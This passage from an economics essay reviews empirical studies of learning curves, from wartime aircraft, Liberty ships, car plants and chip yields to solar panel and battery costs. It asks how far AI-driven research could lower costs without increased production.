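The split in the table is only a rough guide, because the time trend's share of the fall in labour hours depends heavily on the form of the regression. The figures above come from comparing changes from month to month. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer compared the levels of cost and experience instead, the time trend shrank from about 29% a year to between 5% and 7%, and experience accounted for most of the fall. They reasonably prefer the monthly changes, because the errors in the levels regression are strongly correlated from one month to the next, a common problem in experience-curve studies.

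The contract prices are the weakest of the three datasets. The main regression covers only seven branches, and the effect of experience is not statistically significant at the 5% level when the time trend is included. When the researchers let each branch have its own time trend, the effect disappeared, although the new estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original one. They also left out the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods, because its prices rose during the war.

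Nobody knows exactly how much experience manufacturers had before 1940, so for the unit costs and contract prices, the researchers estimated it by broad category. The US built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it, and they therefore assumed that prior experience with each aircraft model equalled a fifth of its wartime production. For the P-61 Black Widow, a fighter with 680 built, this meant prior experience equivalent to 136 aircraft. Other assumptions often gave the time trend a bigger role, but its share stayed below about 70% under plausible ones.

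Products also differ widely from the average. Costs fell steeply with experience for some and little or not at all for others, though some of this variation comes from noisy estimates based on short data series. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer therefore advise governments to check that a product's cost has fallen with experience before subsidising its production.

Perhaps the most important limit is that neither share separates research from other causes, because the researchers had no monthly figures for research on each product. Their measure of experience covers everything that grows with a product's output, including workers' skill, engineers' adjustments and any research the maker paid for along the way. The time trend covers everything else, such as scientific advances, better machine tools and methods borrowed from other industries.

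The time trend and the rest do not correspond to the shares of research and deployment, because the time trend can include savings that came from production. If one shipyard copied a trick that another had discovered by building ships, for example, the time trend would include the saving. The researchers looked for such learning between products by adding total war production to the regression, but the results were inconsistent.

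Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs. Boeing froze the design of the B-17 after 134 aircraft, and later changes were small. Solar panels, batteries and computer chips went through many redesigns as their production grew, so the wartime shares may not apply to them.

### The Liberty ships

Labour hours per unit fell about eight times as fast as total unit costs in the wartime data. One explanation is that aircraft dominate the labour figures and were improving unusually quickly. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also suggest capital deepening, such as the use of better cranes in a shipyard.

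Between December 1941 and December 1944, American yards delivered about 2,500 Liberty ships, cargo vessels built to a standard design, and the labour per ship fell steeply. Leonard Rapping analysed the records in 1965 and attributed the fall largely to learning by individuals and organisations. His paper became a standard example of learning by doing.

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) used historical records that earlier researchers had not. At Calship, one of the largest yards, increases in capital per worker, declines in ship quality, and changes in production technology and capacity use together accounted for virtually all the gain in labour productivity. Thompson measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew.

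The published version of 2001 seems to give learning a slightly larger role. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer summarise it as showing that earlier studies had greatly overestimated learning and that labour productivity rose mostly because of the extra capital. Thompson and Rebecca Thornton then extended the data to 57 types of ship and found that yards might have learnt a good deal from each other, though the size of the effect depended on the method of measurement.

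Thompson's work gives strong reason not to infer learning from labour hours alone. If a yard adds equipment as it builds ships, cumulative production rises along with the equipment, and a regression that omits the equipment attributes its effect to experience. This weakens the wider claim that progress depends on deployment less, because someone still had to build and install the equipment. Falling quality is a bigger problem for that claim, because saving labour by building weaker ships is not progress.

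The same problem probably affects the wartime study's figure of 67% for experience, which is based on labour hours. The other two datasets measure total costs or prices, which include equipment, so their figures of 40% and 46% are probably a better guide to the whole saving.

### Aircraft plants under pressure

The government chose the mix of weapons for military reasons, but it also had to decide which factories would make them. If it sent the most orders to the plants that were improving fastest, the plants with the most experience would show the largest gains even if experience had no effect. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer acknowledge that the hope of repeat orders weakens their argument as it applies to single firms.

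Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found clear signs of this in aircraft production. Ordinary learning-by-doing regressions showed pre-trends, meaning that productivity at the favoured plants was already moving differently before their production increased. He therefore needed a source of orders unrelated to how good a particular plant was.

Ilzetzki used the military's changing need for broad types of aircraft. When strategy called for more bombers, orders rose at every plant that made bombers, efficient or not. He predicted the demand facing one production line in a given month from the output of all the other plants in the country that made the same type. His data came from monthly reports that manufacturers had to file with the air force, covering 61 plants and 83 models. The reports gave the labour hours that went into the last aircraft delivered each month, including hours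 on parts made elsewhere, so a plant could not look more productive by sending work out. He also adjusted for how intensively each plant used its equipment.

At the average plant, total factor productivity rose by about a third of a percent for each extra percent of demand. This is good evidence that demand itself made plants more productive, because the method removes the effect of the government's preference for efficient plants and the productivity measure accounts for capital. Thompson found that the older work on ships had left capital out.

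The gains came mainly from plants already working close to their limits. In the year after a rise in demand, productivity grew 60% to 100% more at plants that had used their capacity heavily at the start of the war than at plants with room to spare. Ilzetzki measured the pressure in several ways, including the number of shifts, weekly hours per worker and local labour shortages. He calls the effect "learning by necessity", since a plant with no idle machines to run has to find a better way to work to meet a new order.

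In 1940, Roosevelt asked for 50,000 aircraft, and the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. In 1944 alone, the industry built about twice that number. Ilzetzki found that busy plants deliberately changed how they worked. They shifted about a tenth of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a rise in demand, and they did more than other plants to limit absenteeism. There is also suggestive evidence that they were quicker to move from nearly handmade aircraft to standard parts on a production line.

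Switching to a production line differs from Arrow's learning by doing. It took a deliberate decision, and carmakers had used production lines for decades. Pressure may have given managers a reason to adopt a method they could have adopted earlier, in which case they learned less from building aircraft than a learning curve suggests. Ilzetzki's estimate can't separate the effect of pressure from that of experience, because a plant that receives more orders gets more of both.

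### What we can conclude about cause

The evidence supports a causal effect of production on cost, but a smaller one than ordinary learning rates imply. The wartime study and Ilzetzki's work both find that extra production made manufacturing more efficient, and because they deal with reverse causality in different ways, they are unlikely to both be wrong in the same direction. Thompson's work on the ships gives good reason to distrust large effects found in labour hours alone.

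What's New Under the Sun similarly concludes that costs will probably fall to some degree if an industry makes more of an existing product, but that records from normal times are too confounded to show by how much. If the wartime shares of 40% to 67% applied to a product with a measured learning rate of 20%, the causal learning rate would be about 9% to 14%. These figures fit a standard product made in a stable way better than one that engineers keep redesigning.

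Both extreme answers to the hundredfold question therefore look wrong. Costs fell during the war partly for reasons unrelated to a product's own production, so if research sped up and factories did not, some cost reductions would not have to wait for output to double. But a large part of the fall did come with each product's own production, and the wartime figures, like the B-17's labour records, cannot show how much of that part laboratories could have achieved instead.

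## What an experience curve is made of

Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production but doesn't explain why costs fall. Workers may get quicker with practice, and engineers may find and fix faults in the process. Growing sales also let a firm build larger plants and pay for formal research. The wartime estimates of the effect of experience include all four causes. But AI without a factory could contribute far more to some of them than to others.

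| Why cost falls | What it needs from production | What AI could do without production |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' practice | Many repetitions of the job | Very little |
| Engineers' fixes | Faults that appear on the line | Predict some faults and plan for them |
| Larger plants | Enough demand to fill them | Design the plants, but not build or fill them |
| Formal research | Money and a reason to spend it | Most of the thinking, and some of the experiments |

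### A car plant's first year

In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2012), Levitt, List and Syverson followed nearly 200,000 cars through a large carmaker's assembly plant over one production year. The plant's software recorded several hundred operations on each car and any defects. The carmaker had just redesigned the car, rebuilt the assembly line and reorganised the workers into teams, so nearly everybody was starting afresh. The equipment then stayed the same all year, which avoids the problem Thompson found in the wartime shipyards, where the effect of extra equipment looked like learning.

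Cars had about 70 defects each in mid-August, about 20 eight weeks later and about 10 by the end of the production year. Each doubling of cumulative production cut defects by about 19%. When Levitt and colleagues added a time trend, it explained none of the improvement, so the gains were tied to the number of cars made rather than to time. Separate inspections of finished cars showed a similar fall. The most serious faults declined fastest, which suggests that managers chose which faults to fix.

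A second shift started seven weeks after the first. Its workers were new to the line and had only watched the first shift for a week. Almost from the start, their defect rate was 5% to 10% lower than the first shift's. They should have made many more mistakes if the first shift's skill had been the main cause of the improvement. The stations that caused the most trouble during one shift also tended to do so during the other, although different people worked there. Keeping absences at the level of a good week all year would have cut defects by only about 1%.

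Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the knowledge became part of the plant's equipment and organisation. In one process they describe, each team wrote its problems on a whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers came round and fixed those they could at a reasonable cost. Once somebody has adjusted a tool or rearranged a workstation, whoever works there next benefits without having to learn anything.

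So practice, which AI could do least about, seems to have mattered little in this plant, while fixes by engineers and managers mattered a lot. An automated engineer could have read the whiteboards every hour instead of every two weeks. It might also have predicted some of the faults, since a fifth of the stations caused about 90% of the early defects. But the carmaker had already built a few dozen prototypes a week to find major problems, and its first mass-produced cars still had 70 defects each. We can't tell from this how many a much better engineer would have foreseen.

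The study covers one plant and measures quality instead of cost. The fall in defects saved only about $29 a car in early warranty claims, though this leaves out later repairs and anything extra buyers would pay for a better car.

### What carries over to the next product

The same plant later added two more versions of the car with the same basic frame and engine. The second version started with far more defects than the first had by then, and took four weeks to catch up. The third never caught up, and over the last 12 weeks of the year it had about 16 defects per car while the others had about 8. The third version's launch also raised defects on the first by almost 30%, perhaps because the people who had been fixing problems on the old car were now busy with the new one.

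The economist Lanier Benkard had found something similar in a study, published in 2000, of the production of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. The labour needed per aircraft fell at first but later rose, which Wright's law cannot explain because cumulative production never goes down. Benkard attributed the rise to the firm losing knowledge it had gained from earlier production. He also found that experience with one version of the aircraft counted only partly towards the next.

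Levitt and colleagues write forgetting as

E_t = δ · (E_(t−1) + q_(t−1))

Here E is the stock of experience, q is the number of cars made in a period, and δ is the share of experience that survives to the next period. The weekly data give a δ of 0.965, so a plant that stopped production for 45 weeks would keep about 20% of its experience. The daily data imply that it would keep only about 3%. But the equation fits the data hardly any better than a simple time trend, so the car plant is weak evidence that firms forget.

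The evidence from aircraft is also in dispute. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas. The study added parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft to the analysis. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines may ask a manufacturer to take spare parts from unfinished planes. These factors explained the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 very well, and including shortages and strikes made forgetting look much less important for Lockheed's TriStar too. After strikes, costs at both companies soon returned to their usual level.

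This criticism applies to forgetting and mostly doesn't affect the other half of Benkard's result, the partial transfer between models. Irwin and Klenow (1994) found a learning rate of about 20% in seven generations of memory chips, but only weak transfer from one generation to the next. Partial transfer also matters more than forgetting for the hundredfold question, because a burst of new designs would bring many of the costly early stages of production that Jovanovic's argument implies. Part of that cost comes from a shortage of people to sort out problems with new products, though, and AI could supply much more of that labor.

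### Engineers and chip yields

Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, reviews research on what firms do to improve and traces the distinction between autonomous and induced learning to a 1965 paper by Levy. Autonomous learning comes from experience itself, while induced learning comes from deliberate efforts to improve a process. A firm can speed up induced learning by assigning more or better engineers to it, without producing more.

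Chipmaking is a good test because progress there depends heavily on yield, the share of the chips a factory starts making that end up working. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) explain in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* that a factory builds many identical chips on each silicon wafer through hundreds of operations, and that tiny particles can ruin the chips. Line yield is the share of wafers that survive the whole process, and die yield is the share of chips on those wafers that pass the final tests.

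If 90% of wafers survive and half the chips on them work, the factory can sell 45% of the chips it started. If engineers raise die yield to 80%, the factory can sell 72%, and the cost of each working chip falls by 37.5% because processing a wafer costs the same whether its chips work or not. Small faults matter because there are many steps. If each of 500 operations spoiled one chip in a thousand, the factory would lose 39% of its chips.

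Nile Hatch and David Mowery found in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) that the learning curve came from deliberate work to improve yields, not incidentally from production volume. As Lapré summarises their results, cumulative engineering drove the yields of new processes, while both engineering and volume mattered for mature ones. New processes also disrupted learning on existing ones by drawing away scarce engineers.

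AI would make this engineering effort plentiful, which looks encouraging for automated research, but engineers also have to learn by experimenting on wafers. Appleyard and colleagues write that many steps in chipmaking rest on know-how more than on science, so changing a process takes a great deal of experimentation. A chipmaker can run many of these experiments in a development facility before it has any customers. Yet Hatch and Mowery found that some knowledge is specific to the place where engineers develop a process, and that the firm effectively loses it when production moves elsewhere. Chipmakers did better when the development site was near the factory and had the same equipment. This is a reason to build better laboratories as well as to learn in the factory.

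A study of a factory that makes tyre cord, the reinforcing material in tyres, gives clearer evidence that laboratory knowledge may not be enough. Lapré and colleagues compared the factory's quality-improvement projects by whether they produced an understanding of causes, a method that worked on the production line, or both. Projects that did both cut waste faster. Projects that explained a problem but produced no tested method slowed progress, and many of these came from experts in the firm's central research department, whose insights weren't ready for full-scale production.

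A superhuman researcher would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but it would face the same gap between its theory of a production line and how the line actually works. The factory closed that gap by running one line as a laboratory. Production lines can therefore serve research without higher sales, although someone still has to build and run them.

Experience can also go to waste when nobody studies it. Lapré describes research on 120 problems that hospital nurses encountered. In 92% of cases the nurses fixed the immediate problem and ignored its possible causes, partly because they were busy. Factories and hospitals probably produce far more information about their faults than anybody has time to analyse. AI could use that information without the factories and hospitals having to grow first.

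### A chemicals firm's research records

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, studied 221 speciality chemicals made by one Fortune 500 company. They fitted an ordinary learning curve to each chemical, then used the firm's cost and research records, and what its staff told them, to find out why some costs had fallen much faster than others.

Costs fell most steeply with experience for the chemicals on which the firm had carried out specific projects, particularly research on the production process. Production experience had generally neither prompted nor informed this research. Cumulative production mattered instead because a chemical that had sold well was likely to go on selling well, and high expected sales made research on it more profitable.

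Suppose a research project costs $100,000 and would save $2 on every kilogram. It is worth doing only if the firm expects to make at least 50,000 kilograms. The firm will therefore study its high-volume products, and their costs will fall most. A regression of cost on cumulative output would then show a strong experience curve, even if the firm learned nothing from producing them.

This is some of the best evidence that research can create an experience curve, because Sinclair and colleagues could see what the firm had done. But it comes from a single company, and the word "generally" means some projects may have started from a problem in production. Staff could also have learnt things on the job and used them without mentioning it.

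### Why research might follow the same curve

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a model in which repeated attempts at improvement lead to a curve like Wright's, whether or not anyone manufactures the product. The product consists of many components, each with its own cost. At each step, an innovator picks a component at random, tries new versions of it and of the components that depend on it, and keeps the changes only if they lower the group's total cost.

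In the simplest case, each component stands alone and its cost lies somewhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 0.1, a random new version has a 10% chance of being cheaper, and on average a success halves the cost. The next success is then twice as hard to find. Progress slows in just the way needed to make cost roughly proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts. When each change affects d components, including the one the innovator picked, cost eventually falls as

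c ∝ t^(−1/(γ·d))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1 and each change affects three components, every doubling of attempts cuts cost by about 21%, much like the learning rate for aircraft or solar panels.

The model matches Wright's law only if the number of attempts grows in proportion to production. That may be true when workers and engineers try out changes as they make things. But if a laboratory or a simulation can make the attempts, cost can fall without more production. A hundredfold increase in attempts would cut cost by 78% when d is 3, and by 54% when d is 6, because more tightly connected designs improve more slowly. The model assumes that attempts are random and that each one is evaluated instantly and correctly. Better researchers would choose more promising changes, but testing how a part wears over ten years may take ten years.

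### Learning curves with two factors

If both research and production lower costs, a regression that includes only production gives it credit for both. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, set out the usual remedy, a two-factor learning curve. In the notation of Wright's law, it is

c = c0 · Z^(−b) · R^(−g)

Here Z is cumulative production, R is spending on research, b is the effect of production and g is the effect of research. If R has grown in proportion to Z, replacing it with a constant times Z turns the equation into an ordinary experience curve with exponent b + g. Leaving out research therefore makes learning by doing look stronger than it is.

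Suppose b is 0.1 and g is 0.22. Doubling production alone then cuts cost by about 7%, and doubling research alone by about 14%. An analyst who knew only the production figures would measure an exponent of 0.32 and a learning rate of 20%. The table compares this analyst's forecasts with the true results.

| What happens next | Analyst's forecast | True change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Production and research both double | −20% | −20% |
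| Production doubles, research stays the same | −20% | −7% |
| Research grows a hundredfold, production stays the same | No change | −64% |

Ouassou and colleagues note that the omission is mostly philosophical as long as research and production grow together, but the hundredfold question concerns a case where they grow at different rates.

The last figure in the table is much less reliable than the others, even if b and g are correct. In the equation, research can make up for any lack of production, and data from years when both grew together can't show whether this is true. Such data also make it hard to separate b from g, just as they make it hard to separate the effects of time and experience. Ouassou and colleagues say that analysts mostly use one factor because they lack the data for two.

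A product may also improve because of research or production in another industry. According to the same review, much of the historical improvement in solar panels came from the semiconductor industry. A two-factor curve for solar panels would miss that contribution unless it also included chips.

### Taking apart the cost of solar panels and batteries

Engineers can avoid some of these statistical problems by writing an equation for a product's cost in terms of things they can measure, such as the materials it uses. They then work out how much each of these contributed to the change in cost.

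A solar panel's cost per watt is its cost per square metre divided by the watts it produces per square metre. Suppose a panel costs $300 and produces 100 watts per square metre, or $3 per watt. Years later it costs $150 and produces 150 watts per square metre, or $1 per watt. If we change the output first, better output saves $1 per watt and the cheaper panel saves the other $1. If we change the panel's cost first, the cheaper panel saves $1.50 and better output saves only 50 cents. Better output therefore accounts for either 50% or 25% of the saving, depending on the order. Using logarithms gives about 37% in either order.

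Gregory Nemet applied this kind of method to solar panels in 2006. Between about 1980 and 2001, larger plants accounted for roughly 43% of the fall in cost and more efficient conversion of sunlight into electricity for roughly 30%. Learning from experience explained little of the change in plant size or efficiency. Universities, which had no production experience to learn from, made many of the advances in efficiency.

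In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) also began with a cost equation, but then attributed the changes in its variables to broader causes: research by governments and firms, economies of scale, and learning by doing. They found that research was the most important cause from 1980 to 2012. Economies of scale were nearly as important after 2001, and learning by doing contributed less than either. MIT News reports that better conversion efficiency was the dominant factor at the level of the panel itself.

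Nemet and the later study differ on how much larger plants mattered before 2001. The estimated shares evidently depend on how a researcher models the savings from a bigger factory, so small differences between them mean little. Both studies still find that production experience played a minor role.

Lithium-ion batteries show a similar pattern. Their price has fallen by about 97% since they went on sale three decades ago. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) uses a cost equation for battery cells to trace the decline to its causes. More than half of it came from public and private research, BEST Magazine reports, and the vast majority of that from chemistry and materials. Economies of scale came second. Learning by doing must have contributed less than a quarter, since it ranked below scale and the two together made up less than half.

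These results support the view that automated research is enough less strongly than they first appear to, because they depend on how a researcher assigns each improvement to a cause. Kavlak and colleagues count only gains from routine production as learning by doing. Most of the engineering that Levitt and colleagues or Hatch and Mowery describe is deliberate, so it could easily count as research, even though it happens in a factory and responds to faults found there. The small share for learning by doing therefore shows that routine repetition matters little, but not that a laboratory could have made all the other improvements alone.

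The method also credits each cause separately, although one may depend on another. If a chemist improves a battery because customers complained that it swelled, the improvement counts as research even though customers found the problem by using the battery. Martin Green, a solar cell pioneer, objects in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019) that the method overlooks chance combinations of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive.

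Faster research can't bring economies of scale unless somebody builds a larger factory and finds buyers for its output. These savings support Erdil and Barnett's argument better than Reed's, because a bigger economy would supply both the builders and the buyers.

### If sales paid for the research

Much of the private research on solar panels happened because people were buying them. Kavlak and colleagues found that policies to expand the market played a key part in cutting costs, mostly through private research and economies of scale. A sceptic can therefore argue that research and deployment are not really separate causes, because without the sales there would have been less research.

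This is a good objection to anyone who concludes from the solar figures that governments should have funded laboratories and ignored markets. It is weaker against a speedup from AI, because in the hundredfold question factories and customers keep their present pace, so sales continue to pay for research. If AI makes research labour much cheaper, the same budget buys far more of it.

Money for research also need not come from selling the product. Governments paid for part of the research on solar panels and batteries, and investors regularly fund products that nobody has bought yet. But if a firm learns about its product only by selling it, outside money can't replace a customer's report of a fault that only appears in use. It is therefore a mistake to count sales revenue as a source of knowledge, as the objection does.

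The incentive to do research is harder to replace, because it depends on how many units a firm expects to sell. Suppose that the earlier $100,000 project, which saves $2 per kilogram, spends $80,000 on analysis and $20,000 on a trial in the plant. If AI makes analysis a hundred times cheaper, the project costs $20,800 and pays for itself after 10,400 kilograms instead of 50,000. Many products that the firm used to ignore become worth studying, even if it sells no more of them than before. Almost all of the remaining cost is the trial, so making analysis cheaper still would save at most another $800, and the trial would take up as much of the plant's production time as it does today.

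## What can be learnt before production and use, and what cannot

A laboratory test or a computer simulation can sometimes replace a trial in the plant. How far research could get ahead of deployment depends on how often this works, and for which technologies.

### Progress without production

Laboratories can improve a technology for years before anybody sells it. Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee collected 13 such cases in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (2015). They chose technologies that had improved by more than 10% a year, which compounds to at least roughly 2.6-fold in a decade, while firms made little or nothing for sale.

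They traced the gains to new materials, new processes and smaller features, all of which researchers can develop without customers. A new compound may carry current better, and a new process may lay it down in purer or more even layers. Smaller features help because halving the length and width of every element on a chip fits four times as many into the same area.

Laboratories also gain experience by making things, as a defender of Wright's law could reply. A team that increases its cumulative output from 10 specimens to 1,000 doubles it more than six times, and at a learning rate of 20% the cost of a specimen would fall by 77%. This kind of experience can be gained without a factory or a market, so automated researchers could gain it faster than people do.

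The 13 cases are weaker evidence about technology in general. Funk and Magee picked them because they had improved rapidly, so we can't tell from them how often laboratory work stalls for lack of production. Most of the technologies also still had small markets. A laboratory can set a record with its best specimen, but customers need thousands that all work for years at a price they can afford. Much of the work needed to achieve that may still have lain ahead.

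Laboratories also use skills gained from producing other things. The National Academies' *Materials Development and Commercialization Process* describes how chips came to have copper wiring. Engineers knew for more than 30 years that copper wiring would make chips faster than aluminium wiring, because copper has about 40% less resistance. But copper spreads into silicon and stops the transistors from working. IBM's researchers found a reliable barrier in 1986, and the company announced chips with copper wiring in 1997. By then IBM had years of practice in plating copper, partly from making printed wiring boards and magnetic heads for data storage. Records that covered only chip production or chip research would leave out this experience.

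### When a laboratory can replace a plant

A drug company has to work out how to make each new drug in quantity. It can do much of this in a laboratory, or leave it until the process reaches the factory. Pisano (1994), in *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, compared 23 such projects. Among drugs made by conventional chemistry, projects that put more emphasis on laboratory experiments finished sooner. Among biotechnology drugs, more laboratory work did not seem to save any time.

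Pisano attributes the difference to how well people understand chemical and biotechnology processes. Chemists have deep theoretical and practical knowledge of theirs, so they can learn in the laboratory what they would otherwise learn in the factory, which he calls "learning-before-doing". Biotechnology relies on living cells, and its manufacturing often depended more on craft than on science, so success in the laboratory was a poor guide to what would happen in the factory.

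The sample is only twenty-three projects, and companies may have done more laboratory work on projects that were easier anyway. The explanation is still plausible, and it implies that biotechnology should become more like chemistry as biologists understand cells better. Faster research would then both produce new drugs and make laboratory work a better guide to factory production.

In *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, Bohn and Lapré use "fidelity" to mean how closely an experiment matches the conditions in which people will apply its results. Aircraft engineers can study a design with equations, a computer simulation, a wind tunnel or a test flight. Each step towards the real aircraft raises fidelity, but usually also adds cost, time and random variation.

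A model can reproduce the behaviour being studied without closely copying the plant. A steel company found that water flows much as molten steel does, so it tested new equipment using scale models and water. These tests could answer questions about flow, but not about how the steel cools. A laboratory can therefore replace a plant only as far as its model is accurate in the respects that matter to the question.

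A simple calculation shows how much this condition limits faster research. Suppose that a laboratory tests N ideas for improving a factory, and that the factory adopts the idea with the best laboratory score. If the ideas' effects follow a bell curve, the average result in the factory is

gain = μ + ρ · σ · m(N)

Here μ is the average effect of an idea, σ is the standard deviation of the effects, and ρ is the correlation between laboratory scores and factory results. The last term, m(N), is how many standard deviations the best of N scores typically lies above the average. It is about 2.5 for 100 ideas and 3.9 for 10,000.

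Bohn and Lapré point out that most ideas make a mature process worse. In the table, the average idea is assumed to lower the factory's output by 1%, with a standard deviation of 1%.

| Correlation between laboratory and factory | Best of 100 ideas | Best of 10,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3% better | 2.5% better |
| 0.5 | 0.3% better | 0.9% better |
| 0.2 | 0.5% worse | 0.2% worse |

If the laboratory is accurate, running a hundred times as many tests roughly doubles the gain. If the correlation is 0.2, the best of 10,000 ideas still harms the factory on average, and the laboratory would have to test more than two million to break even. Better researchers would also propose better ideas and build more accurate models, and in this calculation either improvement would help an inaccurate laboratory far more than running more tests.

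Engineers can raise fidelity without slowing down by experimenting on part of the real process. Bohn and Lapré give the example of a chip built in 30 layers, each taking two days. Engineers suspect that a fault arises in layer 10. If they change that layer and then finish the wafers as usual, the results take at least 42 days, and the normal variation of all 30 layers blurs them. If the wafers contain small test structures that show the effect straight after layer 10, the engineers may have an answer within days.

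This works only if the engineers already know what causes the fault and are confident that the change will not cause problems in a later layer. They still have to check the first production wafers in the factory, but they need this final test less often. An AI system that understood the process better could shorten many experiments in this way.

### A production line as a laboratory

Bekaert, a large maker of steel wire, owned the tyre-cord factory that ran one line as a laboratory after ideas from central research had slowed its progress. Bohn and Lapré blamed the failure of those ideas on low fidelity, meaning that the experiments did not match factory conditions closely enough. A wire factory has hundreds of machines and settings, and its four main stages affect each other strongly, so even testing one stage could give misleading results.

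Lapré and Van Wassenhove report in *Creating and Transferring Knowledge for Productivity Improvement in Factories* that scientific experiments on the laboratory line brought very large gains in productivity. The number of improvement projects completed explained the line's learning curve, and the improvement came from deliberate experiments rather than extra output.

The company then set up three lines in other plants in the same way, but they did not achieve similar gains. Staff on these lines struggled to learn from experiments and relied on ordinary production experience instead. Lapré and Van Wassenhove suggest that support from managers helps such a copy to work, as does having people with varied enough knowledge to solve problems that cross departments.

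Neither of these is inevitable, and AI might make the varied knowledge easy to get. But Bohn and Lapré add that a firm nearly always has to adapt knowledge from elsewhere to local conditions, which takes more experiments. If every factory has to repeat part of the work, the number of factories that allow experiments limits how fast an improvement spreads. The evidence covers only four lines in one company, so it cannot show how common this is.

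Experiments inside a factory can also fail to help. Lapré, Mukherjee and Van Wassenhove found that only a quarter of the quality projects the tyre-cord factory ran over a decade made waste fall faster. The rest had no effect or made it fall more slowly.

Some evidence also suggests that people in factories learn from running them at a larger scale than ever before. In the same factory, the highest output reached so far explained the improvement much better than cumulative output or the passing of time. Lapré notes that Mishina found the same for bombers, and that these are the only two studies that compared all three measures. Both findings fit Arrow's idea that people learn from new problems, since expansion creates them. Running a single experimental line would not reveal the problems of a whole plant working at record output, although a good simulation might predict some of them.

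### What users find out

Some things about a product can be learnt only after it enters use. Nathan Rosenberg, an American economic historian, introduced the idea of learning by using in his 1982 book *Inside the Black Box*, with aircraft as his main example. The parts of an aircraft wear under heat, vibration and repeated stress, and engineers could not predict from theory how long they would last together. Airlines overhauled early jet engines frequently because nobody knew how long an engine could safely run. As flight records accumulated, airlines could lengthen the interval between overhauls.

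If an overhaul costs $200,000 and an airline extends the interval between overhauls from 2,000 to 4,000 flying hours, the cost of overhauls falls from $100 to $50 per flying hour without any change to the engine. Rosenberg distinguished this kind of knowledge, which changes how people operate a product, from knowledge that leads the maker to redesign it.

Laboratories could only partly have replaced this experience. An aircraft that flies 4,000 hours a year needs two years to show that its engine lasts 8,000 hours. An engine on a test stand could run day and night and reach 8,000 hours in about 11 months, but without the dust, salt, weather and repeated take-offs of real service. Unlimited thinking would not shorten an 8,000-hour run, though it might reduce the number of engines that need one.

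Users also invent things. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) traced who first developed each of many commercially successful innovations to a useful state. For scientific instruments, he required published data from the new device as proof. He counted firms and people as users if they gained from using the innovation, and as manufacturers if they gained from selling it.

| Field | Innovations studied | Share developed by users |
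|---|---|---|
| Making fibre-reinforced plastic parts (pultrusion) | 10 | 90% |
| Scientific instruments | 111 | 77% |
| Making semiconductors and circuit boards | 49 | 67% |
| Equipment for attaching connectors to wires | 20 | 11% |
| Tractor shovels | 16 | 6% |

Scientific instruments typically began as devices that scientists had built for their own work. In the early 1950s, for example, it was well known that nuclear magnetic resonance machines, which chemists use to study molecules, would give more detailed results if their magnetic fields were more even. The physicist Felix Bloch suggested spinning the sample rapidly to average out the unevenness, and two of his students built a device to do this. Engineers from Varian, the only maker of such machines, visited his laboratory and had a commercial version on sale by December 1954.

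These results are strong evidence that manufacturers are often not the innovators, but weaker evidence that progress needs deployment. Most of the scientists who invented instruments worked at universities, and much of their work was therefore formal research. Bloch's students confirmed a prediction from theory, whereas learning by using, in Rosenberg's sense, involves discovering something that nobody predicted.

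Von Hippel attributes the high share of innovations by users mainly to who expected to profit. A firm that improves its own production equipment can keep the improvement secret, while an equipment maker has to show it to buyers, who may copy it. A high share for users therefore does not prove that only users could have had the idea, because in many fields manufacturers may have lacked the incentive more than the knowledge. Automated researchers working for a manufacturer could find some of these improvements if the manufacturer had a reason to pay for the search.

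A more recent survey of more than 6,000 American firms, published by Ashish Arora, Wesley Cohen and John Walsh in 2016, covers a much wider range of products. About 16% of the manufacturers had introduced a product new to their industry between 2007 and 2009. Of these, 49% said that their most important new product had originated outside the firm, most often with customers. But inventions from specialists such as universities and research contractors tended to be worth more.

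The survey shows that customers matter to many firms, but also that about half of the leading new products began inside the firm. It does not show what customers contributed. One customer may have reported a fault in an earlier product that no laboratory could have found, while another may have supplied a finished design from its own engineers, which did not require anyone to have used an earlier product.

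### Bounded learning

If production and research each supply part of what a technology needs, neither can sustain progress for long alone. Alwyn Young developed this idea in "Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing" (1993). Like Jovanovic, he holds that experience can improve an existing technology only up to a limit. He adds that invention also depends on learning, because an invention is profitable only if firms can make the product cheaply enough, and their costs depend on society's accumulated experience.

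Suppose that each doubling of output cuts a product's cost by 20%, but only for the first four doublings. If the product costs $100 at first, its cost falls to about $41 and then stays there however many more units the firm makes. Researchers then invent a better version that costs $50 at first, which is more than the old product now costs. One doubling brings the new version down to $40, and four bring it to about $20. Without the invention, the cost would have stayed at $41, and without production in quantity, the new version would still cost $50.

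Faster research could change this. If the version after next started at $25, even its first unit would be cheaper than the fully developed first product, so a firm could skip the $50 version. A hundredfold increase in research might therefore let technologies skip whole generations, without needing the experience those generations would have required.

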